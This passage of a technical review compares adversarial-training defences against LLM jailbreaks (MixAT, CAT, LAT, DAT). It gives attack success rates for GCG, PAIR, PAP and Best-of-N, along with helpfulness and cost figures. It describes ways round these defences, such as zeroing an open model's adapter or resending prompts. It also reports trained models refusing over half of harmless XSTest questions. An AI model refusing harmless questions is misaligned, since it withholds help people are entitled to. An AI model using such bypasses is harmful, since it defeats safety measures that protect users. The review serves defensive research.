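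Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of refusals and of the quality of longer answers. Scores on XSTest and MT-Bench fell on every model. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended tasks, such as writing and reasoning, and GPT-4o marked the answers, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | XSTest, original | XSTest, CAT | XSTest, MixAT | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, CAT | MT-Bench, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
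| Zephyr-7B | 98.8 | 50.0 | 74.0 | 60.3 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 | 68.6 | 61.6 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 | 83.0 | 70.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 | 85.2 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 68.8 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 94.4 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 71.1 | 64.9 | 58.1 |

The original Llama3-8B refused 5 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, and after MixAT it refused 150. Qwen2.5-32B, the most robust of the six models after MixAT, refused more than half. A chatbot that refused this often would frustrate people who asked about medicines, security or crime fiction. CAT causes a similar loss of helpfulness, with an average XSTest score of 56 across the six models, compared with 53 for MixAT. Hu and colleagues retested the MixAT+GCG versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and found a smaller loss, mainly because the original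 models scored only 66.0 and 74.8 in their tests.

XSTest is deliberately hard because its questions contain words that sound dangerous. The MixAT models did much better on Harmless, a set of 40 simple questions that Xhonneux and colleagues phrased like HarmBench requests. The MixAT models answered 85% to 97.5% of these questions, while R2D2 answered 30%. Their refusals thus seem to depend more on alarming words than on whether a prompt is phrased as a command.

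MT-Bench scores also fell, and refusals alone can't explain the drop. After PAP-AT, which trains only on paraphrases, Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.0 on XSTest, so it still answered most harmless questions. Yet its MT-Bench score fell from 85.2 to 70.8, most of the way to MixAT's 66.9. One possible cause is that Dékány and colleagues saved memory by limiting the ordinary chat data to UltraChat samples with fewer than 256 tokens. A model trained on short answers may start to give short answers. Training with longer samples would test this, and might recover some of the lost quality without changing the harmful part of the data.

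The exact size of the MT-Bench loss is somewhat uncertain because the scores differ between versions of the paper. In the first version of *MIXAT*, from May 2025, the score of Qwen2.5-14B fell by 23 points, from 85.3 to 62.3. The October version has new MT-Bench scores throughout, and this model's score falls by 18 points. The attack results and XSTest scores are the same in both versions.

### Adjusting the strength of the adapter

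A developer who finds the refusals too costly doesn't have to train again. The LoRA adapter adds a correction $AB$ to each fixed weight matrix $W_0$, and multiplying this correction by a number $\lambda$ makes it weaker or stronger:

$$W = W_0 + \lambda AB.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the adapter has no effect, leaving the original model unchanged. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the ordinary MixAT model, and larger values exaggerate what the training changed. Dékány and colleagues tried seven values from 0 to 1.5 on the MixAT and CAT versions of Zephyr-7B. Attacks succeeded less often as $\lambda$ rose, and their success rate fell at smaller values of $\lambda$ with MixAT than with CAT. Above 1, both models began to refuse far too often. At each value, the MixAT model was about as helpful as the CAT model or more helpful.

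Dékány and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1 for MixAT, where they see good robustness with minimal loss of helpfulness. "Minimal" understates the loss at $\lambda = 1$, where the model refuses a quarter of XSTest's questions. They ran this experiment only on Zephyr-7B, which had lost the least on XSTest. Scaling would be more useful on Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B, but we can't tell from the Zephyr-7B results how much robustness those models would keep at $\lambda = 0.5$, because a neural network's behaviour need not change in proportion to its weights.

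An attacker who has the weights of an open model and its adapter can also set $\lambda$ to zero to get the original model back, which is much easier than running GCG. MixAT can protect a model that a company hosts, but not one that its users can modify. Dékány and colleagues exclude attacks that change a model's weights from their study.

### How far to trust the numbers

Forty requests are a small sample. If they were a random draw from all harmful requests, six successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 29%. The gap between MixAT and CAT is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences among MixAT's results on most of the six models could easily be noise.

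Dékány and colleagues attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B three times each with PAP, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and GCG, which gives another measure of the noise. Depending on the round, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% to 17.5% of requests for the MixAT model and on 40% to 70% for the released CAT model. PAIR's success rate against CAT varied from 5% to 42.5%, so a single PAIR result for a partly robust model is unreliable. Still, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded was more than twice as high in CAT's best round as in MixAT's worst.

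The XSTest scores of the three MixAT runs on Zephyr-7B with different random seeds varied by more than 25 points, but all three runs had an ALO-ASR of 12.5%, apparently without counting human-written jailbreaks. The main results use the run with the middle XSTest score. Because each XSTest score comes from one run, the differences between MixAT and CAT could be due to chance on most models. The fall from 98.0 to 40.0 on Llama3-8B is too large to be explained by chance.

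To check whether the 40 requests were typical, Dékány and colleagues tested all 240 HarmBench test requests that don't involve copyrighted text, both unchanged and with the attacks PAP, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN. At least one of these five methods succeeded on 16 of the 240 requests (6.7%) against the MixAT version of Zephyr-7B, and on 56.2% against the CAT version. On the original 40, the same methods had succeeded on 0% for MixAT and 70% for CAT, so MixAT still did better on the larger set, but its earlier 0% was partly luck.

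The larger run omitted GCG because it would have taken six days on an A100 for each model. GCG accounts for most of the successful attacks on this model, so 6.7% is not an estimate of the model's overall vulnerability. If GCG also succeeded on 12.5% of the larger set, and only on requests that had resisted the other attacks, the total would be about 19%.

HarmBench also resembles the harmful requests in the training data. XSTest's harmful questions are less similar, and Dékány and colleagues tested 40 of them using plain requests, PAP, TAP and PAIR. None of the four methods succeeded against the MixAT version of Zephyr-7B. PAIR succeeded against the R2D2 model on 87.5% of these questions, compared with 7.5% of HarmBench requests. Much of R2D2's resistance to PAIR therefore doesn't extend beyond requests like those in HarmBench.

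An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer every time. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers to each GCG prompt from the MixAT version of Llama3-8B, at temperatures up to 1.5. The average success rate hardly changed with temperature, but at higher temperatures more prompts got at least one harmful answer in ten. A test that counts one answer per prompt will therefore understate the risk from an attacker who resends a prompt after a refusal.

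### Training cost

All of these methods are inexpensive by the standards of language-model training. The table gives Dékány and colleagues' cost estimates for Zephyr-7B. The H200 is a newer and faster GPU than the A100.

| Method | GPUs | Training time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | $11 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | $11 |
| MixAT+GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | $80 |
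| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | $192 |

MixAT costs about half as much as CAT and a seventeenth as much as R2D2. It costs less than CAT only because it trains for fewer updates. CAT makes 760 updates in 400 minutes, or one every 32 seconds. MixAT makes 300 in 240 minutes, or one every 48 seconds, so each update takes about 50% longer. Paraphrases have more tokens than plain requests, so the GPUs have more to process.

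With 300 updates, CAT would cost around $8, less than MixAT. But in the ablations, a CAT run of this length had an ALO-ASR of 75%, compared with 15% for MixAT. Paraphrases add about $3 to the cost of a short CAT run and remove most of its remaining weaknesses.

The pattern is similar on the larger models. Training Qwen2.5-32B cost $53 with MixAT and $113 with CAT. Adding GCG strings remains expensive. For Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the cost from $30 to $243 and lowered the ALO-ASR from 15% to 5%, a difference of four requests.

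For anyone who wants to improve on MixAT, testing takes more GPU time than training. At the speed Dékány and colleagues report, attacking 40 requests with GCG takes about a day on one A100, three times the eight GPU-hours that MixAT needs to train Zephyr-7B.

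## MixAT and latent adversarial training on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B

CAT and MixAT shift a prompt's embeddings, while latent adversarial training (LAT) applies its shifts in the model's hidden layers. LAT came closest to MixAT among the earlier methods that Dékány and colleagues tested.

### How LAT works

A language model keeps one vector for every token in the prompt. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds something to it. Write $f_\theta$ for the part of the model up to a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ for the rest. Normally the model computes $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$. During LAT, it computes

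$$g_\theta\big(f_\theta(x)+\delta\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon,$$

where an attack chooses the shift $\delta$ by gradient steps, much as in CAT.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted attack, which makes the desired output less likely without targeting a particular bad one. They shifted the activations at a single early layer, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Their experiments covered image classification, text classification and text generation, but not jailbreaks.

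Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adapted LAT to jailbreaks by giving the attack a target. Each harmful request $x$ comes with a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a refusal $y_s$. Let $P_\theta(a\mid x,\delta)$ be the probability of answer $a$ when the shifts are in place. Training then goes as follows:

1. The attack searches for shifts at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, in addition to shifts of the embeddings. Each layer has its own limit, and only the prompt's tokens are open to change, not the answer's. The search minimises $-\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(y_s\mid x,\delta)\big)$, which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely.
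2. With the shifts held fixed, training updates the weights to minimise the same expression with $\hat{y}$ and $y_s$ swapped. The model learns to refuse despite the shifts.
3. Training also includes a loss on ordinary prompts, without shifts, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

The number of gradient steps and the size of the shifts vary between implementations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a comparison method, runs 16 gradient steps per attack, limits the length of the shift to 6.0, and updates the weights four times for each round of attacks. It perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24.

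The loss in step 3 has two versions. The SFT version (supervised fine-tuning) is $-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$, which trains the model to reproduce the answers $y$ in a chat dataset. The KL version is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The SFT version can pull a strong model down towards the quality of the dataset, while the KL version penalises any change from the model's original predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues used SFT for Llama 2 and KL for Llama3-8B, and found that KL generally preserved performance better. MixAT's utility term is of the SFT type.

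### Why perturb hidden layers?

Casper and colleagues argue that a model represents concepts more abstractly in its hidden layers than at its input. A small shift in a hidden layer may therefore trigger a failure that would otherwise require a rare prompt, so developers could train against the failure without finding the prompt. Some shifted states correspond to no possible input, which Casper and colleagues consider an advantage because the attack can then cover failures that a search through real inputs would miss.

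Sheshadri and colleagues cite several earlier studies suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them, which would explain why jailbreaks can bring them back. They argue that training against perturbations to the model's internal activations might remove the mechanisms that produce harmful answers. They say their results support this hypothesis but don't confirm it, and they did not examine what had changed inside the models.

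Their robustness results are good. On Llama3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training without any shifts lowered GCG's rate to 3.9% but raised PAIR's to 14.3%, so the shifts made a clear difference. The Llama3-8B experiments don't separate the effects of hidden-layer and embedding shifts, but the Llama 2 experiments do, and in those the combination was more robust on average. It also used about 1/36 of R2D2's GPU-hours.

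Both groups acknowledge that LAT is hard to tune. The results depend on the layers, the dataset and the size of the shifts, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose that size. In manual tests, Sheshadri and colleagues found that a harmless-sounding backstory could still get their Llama3-8B model to give harmful help. MixAT's persuasive paraphrases often use such backstories.

### The comparison on Llama3-8B

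In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues tested the Llama3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released and trained their own with the public LAT code. Both use the KL version. The table gives percentages, except for the MT-Bench scores. Those scores come from the paper's first version, so they differ slightly from the ones given earlier.

| Llama3-8B | ALO-ASR | PAP | PAIR | Human-written | GCG | XSTest | MT-Bench |
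|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 47.5 | 98.0 | 73.3 |
| LAT, released | 40.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| LAT, own run | 67.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 17.5 | 84.4 | 72.2 |
| MixAT | 25.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 40.0 | 55.6 |
| MixAT+GCG | 15.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 47.6 | 55.2 |

Neither method is better against every attack. At least one attack succeeded on 16 of the 40 requests against the released LAT model and on 10 against MixAT, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models differ much more on individual attacks. GCG succeeded on no requests against LAT and nine against MixAT, while human-written jailbreaks succeeded on ten against LAT and none against MixAT.

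If a company keeps its model's weights private, MixAT looks considerably better than it does in the overall rates. GCG needs the weights, and strings from other models failed against both LAT and MixAT. Without GCG, only PAIR and TAP succeeded against MixAT, on one request each, so its attack success rate would be at most 5%. LAT's would stay at 40%, because none of its failures depended on GCG. LAT's resistance to GCG matters more for a model with public weights.

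LAT preserves more of the model's helpfulness than MixAT. The released LAT model answered 159 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, compared with 100 for MixAT, and lost 6 points on MT-Bench, compared with 18. It did worse on ARC's school science questions. Its score on the easy part fell from 79.1 to 73.1, while MixAT's rose to 80.4. Most of LAT's loss seems to depend on the prompt format, since with the chat template it scored only about a point below the original model.

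MixAT+GCG has the lowest ALO-ASR of the five models, but it refuses more harmless questions than LAT and costs nine times as much to train.

### The runs that Dékány and colleagues trained themselves

The MixAT paper's own LAT run on Llama3-8B had an ALO-ASR of 67.5%, far above the released LAT model's 40%. The resulting model was also more helpful, with an XSTest score of 84.4. The run seems to have changed the model too little, and different settings might correct this. But its ARC-Easy score fell to 57.9, well below the released model's, so weaker training can't be the whole explanation.

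On Zephyr-7B, for which no LAT model was publicly available, Dékány and colleagues tried both versions of the loss on ordinary prompts. With KL, the model answered 93.2% of XSTest's questions, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. With SFT, that share fell to 52.5%, but the MMLU score dropped from 56.2 to 22.9, below the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-choice test. They report that any gain in robustness came with a steep loss of helpfulness.

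Qwen2.5-14B gives MixAT its largest lead over LAT on a model where LAT training did not obviously fail:

| Qwen2.5-14B | ALO-ASR | PAP | PAIR | GCG | XSTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 57.5 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 85.3 |
| LAT, own run | 75.0 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 40.4 | 62.3 |
| MixAT+GCG | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 |

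The 60-point lead probably overstates MixAT's advantage. Dékány and colleagues used the same LAT code that had produced a model well short of the released one on Llama3-8B, and they knew their own method much better than LAT. The two Qwen models also trade off robustness and helpfulness differently. A fairer test would weaken MixAT's adapter until its XSTest score matched LAT's and then compare the attack success rates.

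The MT-Bench scores suggest that MixAT may lose answer quality because of its utility term, and that using KL instead might preserve more of it. All four LAT models trained with KL scored within about six points of the original model or slightly above it. On Zephyr-7B, the LAT model trained with SFT scored 54.4, close to MixAT's 54.3, while the one trained with KL scored 62.1. The evidence is confounded because most of the KL models also gained little robustness and may simply have changed less. The exception is the released Llama3-8B model, which became much more robust with a modest loss on MT-Bench.

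### Training costs

LAT is slightly cheaper than MixAT on the small models. On one H200 GPU, training Llama3-8B cost $7 with LAT and $8 with MixAT, and training Zephyr-7B cost $8 with LAT and $11 with MixAT. LAT took 100 training steps to MixAT's 300 updates, but on Zephyr-7B each LAT step lasted a minute, compared with 25 seconds for a MixAT update.

On Qwen2.5-14B, LAT cost $11 and MixAT $30. Some of this difference may come from the hardware. Dékány and colleagues trained LAT on one H200 and MixAT on two, although MixAT's 99 GB of memory would have fitted on one. The $19 difference is too small to matter to anyone who can afford to test these models. The time spent finding settings that work is likely to cost more, and the failed LAT runs favour MixAT there.

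### A retest by another group

Hu and colleagues tested the released LAT and MixAT+GCG versions of Llama3-8B in February 2026. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench rather than HarmBench, and a different scoring model. They had no stake in either method, so this is the most neutral comparison of the two, though it doesn't include ordinary MixAT.

Besides GCG and PAIR, Hu and colleagues tried Best-of-N, which sends 1,000 randomly garbled versions of a request. They also sampled 1,000 answers to each plain request. An attack counts as successful if any attempt works. The table gives percentages, and its last row is DAT, their own method.

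| Llama3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, 1,000 answers | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 100 | 66.0 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT+GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 36 | 46.4 |

GCG and PAIR succeeded less often against MixAT+GCG than against LAT, although the difference on GCG could be due to chance. Both models were robust when someone repeated a plain request a thousand times. A fifth attack, which the MixAT paper did not include, succeeded on 77% of requests against MixAT+GCG and 94% against LAT.

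The 15% ALO-ASR that Dékány and colleagues measured for MixAT+GCG on this model is therefore weak evidence about attacks outside their set. MixAT+GCG was still more robust than LAT. Even without the fifth attack, the share of requests on which at least one of the other four succeeded was at most 10% for MixAT+GCG and at least 15% for LAT.

LAT's advantage in helpfulness disappeared in Hu and colleagues' retest, where LAT scored 44.4 on XSTest and MixAT+GCG scored 45.6. Dékány and colleagues had measured 63.6 for LAT and 47.6 for MixAT+GCG. XSTest scores are not comparable between the two papers, because the original model scored 98.0 in one and 66.0 in the other. It therefore remains unclear which method causes more needless refusals. The PAIR rates aren't comparable either, because Hu and colleagues allowed 20 attempts per request and Dékány and colleagues allowed up to 60.

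### Do the training prompts cover too little of natural language?

Hu and colleagues argue that poor coverage explains these failures. They distinguish model-specific prompts, which exploit quirks of one model's weights, from data-specific prompts, which are likely to draw harmful answers from many models because those models learned from similar text. As evidence, they tried attack prompts made for Llama3-8B on five other models. Prompts from the fifth attack worked on those models much more often than GCG strings or garbled requests did. The attack therefore exploits a weakness that many models share, and an attacker wouldn't need access to their weights.

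Their remedy is distributional adversarial training (DAT). For each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench's training set, a separate text generator writes 1,000 prompts. Hu and colleagues try them on the target model and keep the 16 that work best. They then train on continuous attacks around these prompts, as in CAT, with a KL loss on ordinary prompts. If $G(x)$ is the set of generated prompts for a behaviour, DAT's set of training attacks is

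$$N_{\text{DAT}}(x)=G(x)+B(0,\epsilon),$$

which is MixAT's formula with different text in place of the persuasive paraphrases. One difference is that Hu and colleagues make $\epsilon$ so large that only the number of gradient steps limits the shifts.

DAT's results also independently support MixAT's central idea. When Hu and colleagues trained on the generated prompts without shifts, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 36% for full DAT. Adding shifts to PAP-AT, which turns it into MixAT, made a similar difference on Zephyr-7B.

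Hu and colleagues back their diagnosis with a theorem. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the model's average worst-case loss over the natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{gen}}$ the same average over the generator's prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{gen}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$, a number between 0 and 1, limits the average distance between the two distributions of prompts. A generator that imitates natural prompts well makes $\varepsilon$ small, so training on its prompts should also protect against natural ones.

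The theorem is correct but offers little support for DAT in practice. Two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can't differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and Hu and colleagues don't measure $\varepsilon$. Their training loss has no lower limit, because they removed the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues had added to CAT. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 also means the training prompts no longer follow the generator's distribution.

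A more serious problem is that DAT trains on prompts from the same generator that produces the decisive fifth attack, so its low attack success rate of 36% partly reflects how well it learned those prompts. MixAT has the same advantage against PAP. On Llama3-8B, DAT did no better than MixAT+GCG against GCG and PAIR, which DAT did not train on. Each attack succeeded on 8% of requests against DAT, compared with 4% for GCG and 3% for PAIR against MixAT+GCG. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests against DAT and 75% against MixAT+GCG, but there was again no clear difference between the two on GCG and PAIR.

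The two further experiments share this limitation, since both measure success with the fifth attack. Raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, and training on the 16 least effective prompts gave much weaker protection than training on the 16 best. These results show that training on more and better prompts from a generator protects against that generator, which is useful but narrower than closing a gap in natural-language coverage.

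Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails because it relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This doesn't fit MixAT+GCG, since only 10% of its attacked training samples start from GCG strings and another model writes the paraphrases without input from the target model. MixAT more plausibly fails because its 40 persuasion strategies are too few and too similar. The number of prompts is unlikely to be the reason, since applying 40 strategies to 100 requests allows 4,000 paraphrases and DAT used only 1,600 prompts.

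DAT's comparison with MixAT is also less neutral than the one between MixAT and LAT, because two of DAT's authors, Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn, helped create CAT, on which DAT builds. Testing both models on attacks that neither trained on would be the natural way to settle the question. Hu and colleagues name two candidates when they introduce the problem, past-tense requests and requests translated into other languages, but report no results for either.
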